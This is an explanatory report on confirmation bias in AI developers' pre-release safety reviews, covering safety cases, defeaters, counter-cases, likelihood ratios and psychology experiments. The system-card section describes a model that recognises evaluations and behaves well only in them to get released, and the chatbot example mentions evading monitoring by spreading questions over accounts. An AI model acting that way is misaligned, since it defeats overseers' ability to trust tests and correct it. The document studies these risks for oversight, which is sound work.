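# Confirmation bias in AI safety reviews, and whether a named person should search for disconfirming evidence before release

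## The proposal, and how an AI model is approved for release

Before an AI developer releases a new model, staff test it for dangerous abilities, write a document explaining why the remaining risk is acceptable, and pass the document to colleagues for review. A senior person or committee then decides whether to release the model. Most of the people involved work for the company that built it, and many of them will expect it to be approved. Confirmation bias, the tendency to seek, interpret and weigh evidence in favour of what one already believes, is therefore a natural worry.

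One proposed remedy is a rule that, before anyone approves the release, a specific person whose name goes on record must search for evidence that the model is not safe enough. This person, the named challenger, looks for disconfirming evidence, which is evidence more likely to appear if the favoured claim is false than if it is true. At least one company has come close to requiring such a search. In September 2026 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, published guidelines titled *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. According to Bu Shuqing (2026), in the Chinese news report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, they include a dissenting report in which another team member looks for flaws in the safety argument. However, the guidelines cover training runs, not the decision to release.

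### The documents and their parts

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides it into four parts: the scope within which it holds, the objectives the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, and the evidence behind those arguments. One objective in the paper's sketch is to keep the yearly probability of an event that kills 1,000 people or more below one in ten million. The developer bears the burden of proof, since readers should assume that the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise.

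Suppose a developer wants to offer a chatbot to the public and worries that someone might use it to make a chemical weapon. The top claim of the safety case is that the chatbot, with its current safeguards, will not give an untrained person meaningful help with such a weapon. Two sub-claims support this. The first is that a filter blocks almost all requests for such help. The second is that staff who monitor accounts will ban anyone who gets past the filter before that person has collected usable instructions. As evidence for the filter, the developer offers a report from twenty chemists who spent two weeks trying to get around it and obtained only harmless fragments. As evidence for the monitoring, it offers the results of a drill in which staff caught nineteen of twenty planted accounts within the hour.

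The chemists are a red team: people who attack or probe a system, or an argument about it, to find its faults.

Suppose a reader notices that all twenty chemists wrote in English. This is a defeater, a reason to doubt the safety case. It shows that the evidence is too narrow for the claim, but not that the filter fails in other languages. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020), a framework for writing and checking safety cases, calls this an undercutting defeater. A transcript in which the filter let full instructions through in Portuguese would be a rebutting defeater, because it would contradict the claim.

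The developer must resolve the doubt. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) treats a case as incomplete until its team has either refuted each defeater or accepted that it holds. The team could repeat the test in thirty languages and perhaps refute the doubt. If the doubt proved correct, the team would have to change the argument or the system, for instance by retraining the filter. A team that dismisses a defeater must also give a written reason. The template in *Defeater Cards* (2026) has a field for this reason, so that later reviewers can audit the decision.

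A counter-case is a structured argument, rather than a list of doubts, that the system is not safe enough or that the safety case fails. For the chatbot, it might be that nobody has tested the filter in most languages, new accounts are free, and a patient person could spread the questions over ten accounts so that no single one looks suspicious. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest giving this task to a different team, whose viewpoint might reveal defeaters the first team did not expect. They also point out that one strong defeater is enough for the counter-case, while the author of the safety case has to secure every step.

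Some developers write a risk report instead of a safety case. A risk report assesses the risk a company's models pose, and need not argue that the company has reached a set safety level. The choice between the two is disputed. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) recounts the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's objection that safety cases have bad effects on how people reason, and his view that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. A challenger could work on either document. With a risk report, the challenger would look for reasons why the stated risk is too low.

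### From test results to approval

Procedures differ in detail between companies. The generic version here is based on the process that Buhl and colleagues propose and on what OpenAI has published. It starts with evaluations, which test what the model can do and how well its safeguards hold. A safety team then uses the results to draft the case or report. An internal review team, ideally one that did not help with the draft, checks the argument and sends back questions. Once the reviewers are satisfied, the document goes to executives, who approve the release, refuse it or attach conditions. The board of directors, or one of its committees, is notified and may ask for an explanation of the decision.

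The sign-off is the executives' recorded approval, and a model may need more than one. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages, each with its own safeguards. By the time public release comes up, staff may have used the model for some time, which gives them useful experience of it and also a settled opinion. The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* describes one real arrangement for the upper end of the approval chain. An advisory group makes a recommendation, company leaders accept or reject it, and a board committee oversees them. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting that framework in August 2026.

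The process has four roles, author, tester, reviewer and approver, which are worth keeping separate because bias can enter at each. The author chooses the wording of the top claim and the evidence for it, and an author who already thinks the chatbot is fit for release may never think to check how it behaves in Portuguese. Testers decide which attacks to try, when to stop, and whether a borderline answer counts as a failure.

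Reviewers receive a finished argument in the order and vocabulary its author chose, and they can check the steps on the page more easily than they can notice a missing one. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) attributes much of the difficulty in finding defeaters to assumptions left unstated in the case.

The approver may see little more than a summary and a recommendation. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) argues that a good safety case used to be a sign that the people behind it understood the system, but that haste and AI-written documents have weakened this inference. An executive can now sign a coherent case that nobody involved in the decision fully understands.

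Buhl and colleagues recommend that developers assign the creation, review and stress-testing of a safety case to different parts of the organisation. But they note that an ethics board, though more independent than an internal safety team, tends to have less time and less hands-on knowledge of the models.

### Attacking the model and attacking the argument

The term "red-teaming" can mean trying to make the model do something harmful, or asking whether the developer's conclusion follows from the evidence. Buhl and colleagues include the first kind in their sketch of a safety case, where reports from external red-teamers serve as evidence. For the second, they suggest that a regulator could receive a "risk case" from a third party, or a red-team of the safety case itself, to help reduce confirmation bias.

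In the chatbot example, the chemists could work for two months instead of two weeks, and find and close fifty holes in the filter, without anyone asking whether a banned user can open a new account. That work would strengthen the first sub-claim but not the second. A company can therefore do a lot of model red-teaming, barely challenge the argument, and still truthfully say that its testing was extensive. If the named challenger's job were another round of attacks on the model, the rule would add more of the kind of testing companies already do most.

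However, Feakins and colleagues note that industry authorities, including the UK Ministry of Defence, considered and rejected risk cases, which argue the opposite side. They add that risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases, not accompany them. The rejection therefore seems a stronger objection to abandoning the safety case than to assigning someone to attack it, but it is a reason to be cautious about assuming that safety engineers already endorse the practice.

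### Problems that resemble confirmation bias

Weak reviews can have causes other than confirmation bias, and a named challenger would not fix all of them. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) critiques a safety case from Google's AI laboratory. It mentions conflicted incentives, groupthink and commercial time pressure as well as confirmation bias.

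A reviewer who owns shares in the company and would gain from an early launch has a financial conflict of interest. The reviewer may see a flaw and keep quiet about it, in which case a duty to search for flaws achieves nothing. The remedy is to change who gains from the verdict, or to use external review, in which people outside the company assess the developer's argument.

Groupthink arises when members of a team converge because they value agreement or hear each other's opinions too early. The order of work matters more here than assigning someone to search for disconfirming evidence. The reviewers of the DeepMind case recommend that each person assess the main questions alone before the group discusses them. Time pressure is a separate problem, because even an open-minded reviewer will miss things in two days that they would find in two months. One round of the DeepMind review took six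 people about four person-months, far longer than a company close to launch would like to wait.

Confirmation bias can lead a reviewer to look mainly for evidence that supports the safety argument, even when the reviewer has no stake in the outcome, works alone and has plenty of time. In practice, it is mixed with other causes of one-sided review, such as financial interest, group pressure and lack of time. A named challenger addresses confirmation bias most directly, but a challenger with stock options and three days to work would face most of these problems at once.

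### How safety cases came to AI

The British nuclear industry formally introduced the safety case in 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues. At the time, assurance in energy, petrochemicals and transport mostly meant following set design rules. Buhl and colleagues write that accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led people to question this approach, because a company could follow every rule without examining the safety of its system as a whole. The safety case made the company responsible for that examination. It later spread to defence, aerospace and self-driving cars.

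Their 2024 paper helped bring the method to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that although practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective, there is little empirical proof, and critics have long complained that they give false assurance. They also conclude from the older industries that a capable review body is essential, since errors and confirmation bias can otherwise affect the result significantly. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since written safety cases into their policies. OpenAI describes safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and concedes that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

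Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, argue that the AI field adopted the form of the safety case without much of the work that supports it. In their discipline, a safety case begins with the design of a system and continues until its retirement. It rests on hazard analysis, in which engineers list what could cause harm, estimate how likely and how severe each harm is, remove the hazard or reduce the risk, and record who accepts whatever risk remains. AI safety cases, by contrast, tend to be based on whether tests have found anything dangerous by the point of deployment. Feakins and colleagues point out that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not because the test planes stayed in the air. They also find faults in the arguments of AI safety cases. In one published template, a claim that an AI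 system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks is followed directly by evidence, with no argument for why that evidence is enough. The danger is that the document rubber-stamps a decision, which safety engineers call "paper safety".

They mostly criticise research papers and templates, not the internal documents behind an actual release, and Buhl and colleagues advised developers to start the case early and keep updating it after launch. The criticism is still a problem for the proposal, because if a company writes its safety case at the end of development, a challenger who arrives just before sign-off is too late to influence the design and can only object to the document or ask for delay. Bloomfield and Rushby see the same limitation in external reviewers, who are a good defence against confirmation bias but usually join near the end.

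### What could count as evidence

The most direct test of the proposal would be a trial that assigned a named challenger to half of a large set of release decisions and later checked which models proved dangerous. But only a handful of companies make such decisions, and catastrophic harm is rare enough that the later check would reveal little. The proposal therefore has to be judged mostly on indirect evidence.

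Theory can explain how favouring a conclusion might distort a review, but not how often it does. Experiments on individuals can measure the bias, and the most relevant use experts and realistic material. Experiments on groups can compare an assigned objector with other sources of disagreement, but on problems much smaller than a model release. Records from other high-stakes fields can show how the role holds up over years of use, but it is hard to credit the role with a good outcome when nobody knows what would have happened without it. Developers' written procedures establish what companies have undertaken to do, which may differ from what their staff do under a deadline. Published reviews of safety cases and risk reports are the evidence closest to the decision at issue. They can show that a developer's argument has a serious gap, but the gap alone is not enough to establish whether bias,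 money, conformity or haste caused it.

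## How favouring a conclusion can distort the review of a safety case

An honest and capable reviewer can still approve a model too easily. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* treats writing a safety case as an example of motivated reasoning. Psychologists divide such reasoning into two kinds: accuracy-oriented, where people want the right answer, whatever it is, and goal-oriented, where they want a particular answer. A developer writing a safety case for its own model may well slip into goal-oriented reasoning, because the document is meant to show that the model is safe.

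### Choosing tests, reading results and deciding when to stop

Biased search means choosing tests that are likely to give the desired answer. Suppose a company wants to show that its model cannot carry out a serious cyberattack. It cannot let the model attack a real bank, so it uses proxy tasks, which stand in for a real attack. Barrett and colleagues warn that confirmation bias could lead developers to pick proxy tasks that are less likely to bring out the dangerous ability. In their example, the task is too difficult, so a model that fails it looks harmless even though it might have managed an easier task that was still a sign of danger. This can happen without intent, because a developer who expects the model to fail has little reason to look for a task on which it would succeed.

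Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, recommend stating separately what a test measured and what it is supposed to show. If the measurement is that a model failed twelve exercises, it takes a further argument to reach the useful claim that the model cannot carry out a serious attack. They illustrate the gap with a Second World War example. The US Army Air Force counted bullet holes in planes that had returned from combat, and found 1.73 per square foot in the fuselage but only 1.11 in the engines. The statistician Abraham Wald advised armouring the engines, although the counts seemed to favour the fuselage, because planes with heavy engine damage had not come back to be counted. The sample was one-sided even though nobody in the example had a reason to prefer the fuselage, so a one-sided sample does not prove that a reviewer is biased.

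A team can also choose good tests but misread the results. Biased interpretation means looking for reasons to discount a result only when it is unwelcome. Suppose one of the twenty chemists attacking a chatbot's filter obtains usable instructions for a weapon. A reviewer who believes in the filter may point out that the chemist was using last month's version, or that the instructions are in a textbook anyway. Either point might be fair. But if the other nineteen chemists also used last month's version, the reviewer should discount their failures to get through for the same reason.

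Biased stopping means ending a search for evidence once it gives the answer you wanted. Suppose the staff who monitor accounts catch only eleven of twenty planted accounts in a drill. The team finds a fault in the drill, fixes it, and runs it again. On the third attempt the staff catch nineteen, and the team writes up the result. If they had caught nineteen the first time, nobody would have checked the drill for faults. The team therefore tends to correct only the mistakes that make the system look worse.

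### How much a passed test is worth

Probability theory can show how much damage these habits do. Let c be the claim that a model is safe and e the evidence, which here is a passed test. P(e|c) is the probability that a safe model would pass, and P(e|not c) is the probability that an unsafe model would pass. The likelihood ratio compares them:

P(e|c) / P(e|not c)

The further this rises above 1, the more a pass should increase belief that the model is safe. At exactly 1 the pass is worthless, because safe and unsafe models pass equally often. Bloomfield and Rushby trace the idea to the wartime codebreaking of Alan Turing and I. J. Good, and Good's original measure was the logarithm of this ratio. They also give a popular alternative that makes the same comparison on a scale from −1 to 1:

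(P(e|c) − P(e|not c)) / (P(e|c) + P(e|not c))

This measure is near zero for weak evidence and negative for evidence against the claim. Crupi, Tentori and Gonzalez list it among eight rival measures and credit it to Kemeny and Oppenheim (1952).

Suppose reviewers are 90% confident that a model is safe before they test it. Imagine 1,000 such models, of which 900 are safe. If 95% of the safe models and 80% of the unsafe ones pass the test, 855 safe models and 80 unsafe ones pass. A pass then raises the reviewers' confidence from 90% to only 91.4% (855 of 935). If just 10% of unsafe models pass, confidence rises to 98.8% (855 of 865).

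| | Weak test | Strong test |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that a safe model passes | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Probability that an unsafe model passes | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Likelihood ratio of a pass | 1.19 | 9.5 |
| Kemeny–Oppenheim measure of a pass | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| Belief that the model is safe after a pass | 0.914 | 0.988 |
| Belief that the model is safe after a failure | 0.69 | 0.33 |

Someone writing a safety case can truthfully report that the model passed, whether the test was weak or strong. A biased search for evidence makes a weak test more likely, and the reader cannot detect this from the result. The reader needs to know how often an unsafe model would have passed the same test. Developers can sometimes find this out by deliberately training a model to misbehave and then testing it.

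Running more weak tests helps less than one might expect, because tests written by the same team tend to have the same blind spots. Ten passes on the weak test would raise confidence to about 98% if they were independent, but an unsafe model that passes one test will probably pass the others. Bloomfield and Rushby show that a second piece of evidence adds most when it would be unlikely given the first piece alone, but likely if the claim were also true. Another pass after a series of passes is unsurprising and so adds little, and they recommend looking for a different kind of evidence.

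In biased interpretation, the reviewer changes the numbers after seeing the result. A failure on the strong test should reduce confidence from 90% to 33%. If the reviewer then decides that the test was unreliable and that half of all safe models would fail it, confidence falls only to 83%. That estimate may be correct, but it also lowers the likelihood ratio for a pass from 9.5 to 5. A reviewer who uses one estimate for passes and another for failures can stay confident whatever the result.

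To illustrate biased stopping, suppose the team plans to run the strong test up to ten times, stop at the first pass, and report only that pass. If the runs are independent, an unsafe model has a 65% chance of passing at least once, so the reported pass should raise confidence to about 93% rather than 98.8%. A reader who also saw nine failures before the pass would conclude that the model was almost certainly unsafe. Recording every run would solve much of this problem, even if the team still chose when to stop.

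The likelihood ratio also helps explain an objection to system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model and how they tested it. The objection is that a system card might look the same if the company had released a deceptive model, mistakenly believing it had checked the model properly. A model that recognised the tests and behaved well in order to be released would produce the same reassuring results as a safe one. P(e|not c) would then be close to P(e|c), and the card would be weak evidence of safety however long it was. The problem gets worse if the company uses the same tests to guide training and releases the first version that passes them. Any version it released would then have passed, even one that had learned to behave well only in those tests.

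This is an objection to the evidence, and does not show that the model is unsafe. The developer can answer it by explaining why an unsafe model would have produced different results. It could argue that it would have caught earlier versions from the same training run, which would have been less skilled at deception. It could also argue that the model cannot keep up a deception at all, although this becomes harder to argue as models improve, or point to tests that it kept out of training. Each answer would give a challenger something specific to check, which is more useful than a general suspicion that the model might be pretending.

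### What Assurance 2.0 asks of authors and reviewers

Assurance 2.0 is Bloomfield and Rushby's attempt to protect against confirmation bias at every step of writing a safety case. They also want to avoid overcorrecting, which can fill a case with unnecessary evidence and lead reviewers to reject good systems.

To assess evidence with this method, people consider how likely they would be to see the same result if the claim were false. In one example, a developer offers evidence that a test oracle, the part of a testing system that decides whether each output is correct, worked well on the previous version of the software. The requirements have changed a little since then. Without more information, the old results don't show whether the oracle works for the new requirements, so the Kemeny–Oppenheim measure is zero, even though the evidence sounds strong. An AI company that reuses last year's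 filter tests for this year's model has the same problem.

Bloomfield and Rushby do not usually recommend putting exact numbers on these probabilities, and think "low", "medium" and "high" are often enough. Much of the benefit comes from having to consider the contrary view at all. A little evidence from AI supports this. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* reports that the exercise was valuable but the resulting ratings were not directly useful.

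The method is also meant to expose missing steps in the argument. Each set of sub-claims should guarantee the claim above it, not just suggest it. For the chatbot, "the filter blocks almost all requests" and "staff ban anyone who gets past it in time" do not guarantee that the chatbot will give no meaningful help. The author also needs a side-claim stating the condition that makes the step valid, which here is that there is no third route to the instructions, such as spreading the questions over several accounts. Writing down the side-claim lets reviewers challenge it, even if they might never have thought of that route themselves.

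Anyone with a doubt attaches it to the part of the argument it concerns. Bloomfield and Rushby allow the doubt to be as vague as "I think there is something wrong here" at first, but someone must later either dismiss it as unwarranted or turn it into a specific defeater and investigate. Until then, the claim it targets counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on it, up to the top-level claim of the case.

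The team can keep a refuted defeater in the file for the next person who has the same worry. If a defeater proves correct but the flaw is insignificant, the team can openly accept it as a residual doubt instead of changing the system or the argument.

Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a separate team working in complete isolation may write a counter-case that has little to do with the original argument and raises irrelevant objections. They suggest building the counter-case from the original instead, by attacking its claims and defending the doubts it has already answered. In a related method, eliminative argumentation, the author starts from the claim "the system is unsafe" and tries to refute it. The idea goes back to Francis Bacon, who proposed in 1620 that one could establish a theory by refuting the reasons it might be false.

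The remedy for biased stopping is to treat the work as finished only when the case is indefeasible, meaning that its authors and assessors have considered all credible doubts and are confident that no remaining doubt could change the decision. Barrett and colleagues reproduce a statement that an evaluator could sign at this point. It includes declarations that the evaluator has "actively explored doubts" and has identified what evidence could disprove the claim, so it would be harder to sign casually than a form marked only "approved".

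However, someone still has to decide which doubts are credible, and a person who wants to release the model may demand too much evidence before taking a doubt seriously. The method makes such a decision visible but does not prevent it. In their safety case templates for autonomous systems, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) list personal bias as a possible source of doubt about a case, but treat techniques for reducing it as out of scope.

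The evidence that Assurance 2.0 works is also thin. Its inventors wrote that the usefulness of counter-cases still needed evaluation, and later said the same about the best ways to raise and manage defeaters. Barrett and colleagues describe interviews with 19 practitioners, at most two of whom mentioned Assurance 2.0 as a way of gaining confidence in a safety case.

If the reasoning behind the method is right, a named challenger should help even without a strong opinion about the model. The challenger would ask how an unsafe model would have performed on each test, tie doubts to specific claims, and object if someone tried to sign while a doubt was unresolved. An ordinary reviewer could do all this too, but might not think to if they expect approval, which is the reason to name someone.

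### Which doubts to investigate first

Barrett and colleagues describe how a developer could organise the search. The company assembles a team with varied expertise, which attacks its own argument in regular sessions. In one technique, the pre-mortem, members imagine that the safety case has failed and ask what the most likely reason would be. The company then appoints one or more internal challengers, who know the subject but did not help to build the case. Outside reviewers come last. The team revises the case after each round of criticism. The internal challenger is close to the role that the proposed rule would create, although Barrett and colleagues do not ask for the person to be named on record.

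A challenger with a week to work cannot investigate everything, so they also propose an order of priority. Defeaters that threaten the logic of the argument come first. Next are those that would force the company to make large changes if they proved correct, because such changes could make work on smaller problems irrelevant. Each remaining defeater gets a score:

(weight × probability + weight × impact) / (weight × effort)

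Probability is the estimated chance that the defeater is correct. Impact is how much confidence in the main claim would rise if the team refuted the defeater. Effort is the relative work needed to settle the matter. Each runs from 0 to 1, and the team sets the three weights in advance.

Their example concerns a claim that a company could detect a new kind of cyberattack and take its model offline within seven days. One defeater is that past attacks of new kinds have gone unnoticed for weeks. With all weights set to 1, it scores 1.38 (probability 0.75, impact 0.08, effort 0.6). Another is that managers under pressure might ignore the shutdown procedure, which scores 0.85 with the same weights (probability 0.65, impact 0.03, effort 0.8). The team should therefore investigate undetected attacks first.

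The method is useful for making people explain their priorities, but its scores should be treated with caution. In the example, impact is so small compared with probability that it barely affects the result. Barrett and colleagues advise teams to check how much the ranking depends on the weights. The formula also has no term for how much harm would follow if the defeater were correct.

The impact figures come from multiplying the confidence in each part of the argument. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, no longer recommend this calculation for general use. They point out that it lets an author increase confidence in the conclusion by deleting part of the argument. A team could keep the ranking and calculate impact another way.

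The more serious problem is that bias can enter the score. Suppose the person scoring the defeaters trusts the company's monitoring, and gives undetected attacks a probability of 0.40 instead of 0.75. The score falls to 0.80, and the defeater drops to second place. Someone who already believes the model is safe will tend to give low probabilities to reasons why it is not. Barrett and colleagues tested estimates from 50 simulated experts, all copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. The panel gave a 66% probability to the concern that evaluators under pressure may bias their choice of tasks. Its answers hardly varied when the researchers repeated the procedure, but copies of one model can give the same wrong answer. A simpler safeguard would be to let the challenger set the probabilities, or at least write them down before seeing the safety team's.

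### When looking for a "yes" is a good strategy

In 1987 the psychologists Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha argued that looking for confirming cases is not generally a mistake. They thought much of what researchers called confirmation bias was better described as a positive test strategy, in which people test a hypothesis by checking cases where it predicts a "yes". These tests can still bring bad news, because the answer may be "no", and under common conditions they are the quickest way to discover that the hypothesis is wrong.

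Suppose there are a hundred types of request for dangerous information, and a red team believes that a chatbot's filter fails on ten of them. The filter does fail on ten, but only eight of those are on the team's list. If the team tests a type on its list, it has a two in ten chance of finding that it was wrong. If it tests one of the other ninety, the chance is two in ninety. Positive testing, which here means testing the types on the list, works better in this case because failures are rare and the list is about the right length.

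Testing only the listed types works badly when the list is too short. Suppose the filter fails on all ten types on the list and on twenty others. Every test of a listed type will confirm what the team believes, and the team could keep testing them indefinitely without learning that the filter fails on three times as many types as it listed. Only tests of unlisted types can reveal this, and each has about a 22% chance of doing so.

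What counts as a positive test depends on the hypothesis. A positive test of the hypothesis that the filter works in normal use is a normal request, which will almost always go well even if the filter has serious flaws. If the hypothesis is that the filter fails in Portuguese, a positive test is a dangerous request in Portuguese. A red team that looks for failures where it expects them is therefore also using the positive test strategy, and it is right to, because random testing would rarely hit a rare failure.

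If Klayman and Ha are right, a named challenger would probably be most useful as a source of new ideas about how the model could fail, which the challenger could then test in the usual positive way. Telling the existing team to try harder to prove itself wrong should achieve less, because the team would still be working from the same list of possible failures. This is also a reason to choose someone whose knowledge differs from the team's, such as a person who speaks other languages or has worked in fraud prevention.

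### One-sided reasoning in a group that disagrees

The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber defend one-sided reasoning on different grounds. Their argumentative theory of reasoning, published in 2011, holds that people evolved the ability to reason mainly to persuade others and judge their arguments, rather than to find the truth alone. *Confirmation Bias as a Cognitive Resource in LLM-Supported Deliberation* (de Jong, Jacobsen and van Berkel, 2025) explains how, on this theory, confirmation bias can be useful. Each person collects the best arguments for one position, which divides the work efficiently, and the others look for flaws in those arguments. The group can then reach a better answer than its members would separately.

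This requires members who really disagree but share an interest in finding the truth. When everyone holds similar views, nobody examines the arguments closely, and the same bias leads to poor decisions. A safety team, a review team and a group of executives who all expect to release the model are close to this situation. If the theory is right, discussing the safety case for longer is unlikely to help them much.

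Barrett and colleagues similarly compare the developer to a defence lawyer. Nobody expects a defence lawyer to be impartial, because the prosecution is biased in the other direction and their contest is a fairly reliable way to reach a verdict. On this view, the people writing a safety case may argue as strongly as they like, provided that someone argues against them. But a trial also has a judge or jury with no stake in the result, and a prosecutor with the time and powers to gather evidence. A challenger inside an AI company would have to persuade executives who may want to release the model, and might be one person facing a large team. In that case, the challenger's bias would be unlikely to offset the team's.

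The argumentative theory also raises a doubt about assigning the role at all. de Jong and colleagues think that AI systems make poor challengers in a live discussion, partly because they have no real goals, beliefs or social stakes, so their arguments can seem artificial. A similar problem could arise with an employee who is assigned to oppose a release but expects the model to be safe. This person would have little motive to search hard, and colleagues who knew that the objections were part of the job might not take them seriously.

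Assurance 2.0 gives more reason for optimism about a challenger who does not already doubt that the model is safe, because its questions are useful whoever asks them. An untested language, for example, is a gap in the evidence even if the person who points it out is not worried about it. If Mercier and Sperber are right, however, a company would do better to find an employee who already has doubts, and give that person the time and authority to build the case against release.

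## Experiments on individuals: does the bias reach expert reviewers?

Psychologists have measured confirmation bias mainly in students, who solved puzzles or read about political questions for an hour or so. They have studied people who review evidence for a living far less often, and the results vary by profession.

### Number puzzles and the death penalty

The best-known experiment on biased search is a number puzzle. Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, told 29 psychology undergraduates that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a simple rule. They tried to discover it by writing down other sets of three numbers, and Wason told them whether each set followed the rule. He asked them to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order.

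Only six students got the rule right the first time. Thirteen announced one wrong rule, nine announced two or more, and one never announced a rule. The most common wrong answer was that the numbers go up in twos. A student with this idea might try 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24, and get a "yes" both times. A set like 1, 2, 9 would expose the mistake, because it breaks the student's rule but follows Wason's. Of the 22 students whose first answer was wrong, 15 never tried a set that conflicted with their own idea. The 22 stopped after 3.7 sets on average, compared with 8 for the six who succeeded.

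Students did not always change their approach after hearing that their rule was wrong. In 16 of 31 cases, the next set they tried still followed that rule. One student announced almost the same rule three times in different words.

These students had nothing to gain from any particular answer, so people can evidently stop testing too early without wanting their hypothesis to be true. But Wason chose a rule much broader than the one most people would guess, which is when a positive test strategy works worst. He also asked the students to use as few sets as possible, which may have encouraged them to stop. The failure rate is therefore a poor guide to how often people make this mistake at work.

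Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper tested for biased interpretation in 1979. They picked 48 Stanford students with firm views on the death penalty, half for and half against, from a survey of 151. Each student read about two invented studies, one concluding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it does not. The students then read criticisms of each study and rated it on a scale from −8 to 8. Guess and Coppock repeated the experiment online with 118 people in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (2018) and got similar results.

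| | Supporters, 1979 | Opponents, 1979 | Supporters, replication | Opponents, replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How well conducted: study finding deterrence | 1.5 | −2.1 | 4.0 | −0.6 |
| How well conducted: study finding none | −1.6 | −0.3 | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| How convincing: study finding deterrence | 1.4 | −2.1 | 4.0 | −1.5 |
| How convincing: study finding none | −1.8 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.7 |

Lord and colleagues' second and more famous conclusion, that mixed evidence pushes the two sides further apart, has found little support in later studies. Supporters reported moving 1.5 points further in favour of the death penalty, and opponents 1.7 points further against, but these were the students' own estimates of how much they had changed their minds. Guess and Coppock note that no replication comparing opinions before and after has found the effect. The original experiment also had no control condition.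 When Guess and Coppock randomly varied how much evidence people saw for each side, supporters and opponents both moved in the direction of the evidence. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, had already concluded that real polarisation happens but is infrequent.

The part that replicates is a problem for safety reviews, because reviewers may well judge a test more harshly when they dislike its result. The other part failed to replicate, so a challenger may still change colleagues' minds to some extent, even when those colleagues complain about the quality of an unwelcome finding.

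In the 1979 experiment, students on both sides reported moving towards a study's conclusion when they had read only a short summary of it. They diverged after reading the methods, the criticisms and the replies. By then, opponents said that the study finding deterrence had moved them 0.9 points further against the death penalty. These are also self-reports and deserve the same caution, but extra detail plausibly gives people more material for explaining a result away, and a hundred-page safety case contains plenty of detail.

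### Choosing what to read

In a third kind of experiment, people state an opinion and then choose what to read from a list of articles, half of which support that opinion. Hart, Albarracín and colleagues (2009) combined these experiments in a meta-analysis, *Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct*, and found that people preferred supporting information by an average of 0.36 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.34 to 0.39). *Preference-driven biases in decision makers' information search and evaluation* (2013) reports that the analysis covered 91 studies and that the average is equivalent to choosing 1.92 supporting items for every opposing one.

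Results varied widely around the average. In some conditions the preference for supporting information exceeded two standard deviations, while in others people preferred opposing information. The bias was stronger when people were committed to a view, when it touched their values, and when they were closed-minded. It was weaker when they felt confident, because someone who is sure of a view has less to fear from an opposing article. On this evidence, a reviewer who calmly expects the model to be safe may search more fairly than one who has spent a year arguing for its release. However, Hart and colleagues caution that confidence and commitment often go together in practice.

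The bias reversed when opposing information would help with the task, which is the most useful finding for the proposed rule. People who expected to debate wanted to read the other side's arguments because they had to prepare a rebuttal, while people who expected to write an essay defending their own view wanted supporting material. The author of a safety case has a job like the essay writer's. Giving someone the job of challenging the case should change what they look for, even if it doesn't change what they believe. But the people in these experiments were mostly students choosing among four titles, which takes much less effort than finding an untested weakness in an AI model.

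In a set of experiments included in the meta-analysis, Eva Jonas and colleagues (2001) compared people who chose articles one at a time with people who chose them all at once. In their first experiment, the bias was 1.25 standard deviations for the first group and 0.40 for the second. If the same is true of safety tests, a team should choose all its tests before it sees any results.

In 2005 Jonas and colleagues measured how strongly people choosing a gift preferred supporting to opposing information. The bias was 2.24 for people choosing for themselves and 2.76 for advisers whose choice was binding, but only 0.76 for advisers who made a recommendation. In a second experiment, advisers with a binding choice preferred opposing information (−0.81) unless they were going to meet the client. In that case they preferred supporting information (1.14), perhaps because they wanted to be ready to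 defend their choice.

Gifts are very different from AI models, but other research also suggests that accountability can make bias worse. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed this research in 1999 and concluded that accountability encourages self-critical thinking mainly when people know about it before they form an opinion, they don't know what their audience wants to hear, and the audience cares how they reached their answer. An executive who has to defend a release to the board meets few of these conditions. A challenger could meet more of them if the company judged the quality of the search rather than whether it produced an objection.

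### Forensic examiners

Forensic examiners are among the closest comparisons for safety reviewers. They are trained professionals who judge ambiguous evidence, often for an organisation that already has a suspect, and their mistakes can do serious harm. Researchers have tested them by giving them contextual information that should not affect their judgement.

*Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (2025) describes an early experiment in which fingerprint examiners looked again at pairs of prints they had judged before. They changed 17% of their judgements after the researchers led them to believe that the suspect had confessed or had a verified alibi. This often-cited figure represents only four of 24 decisions, made by six examiners.

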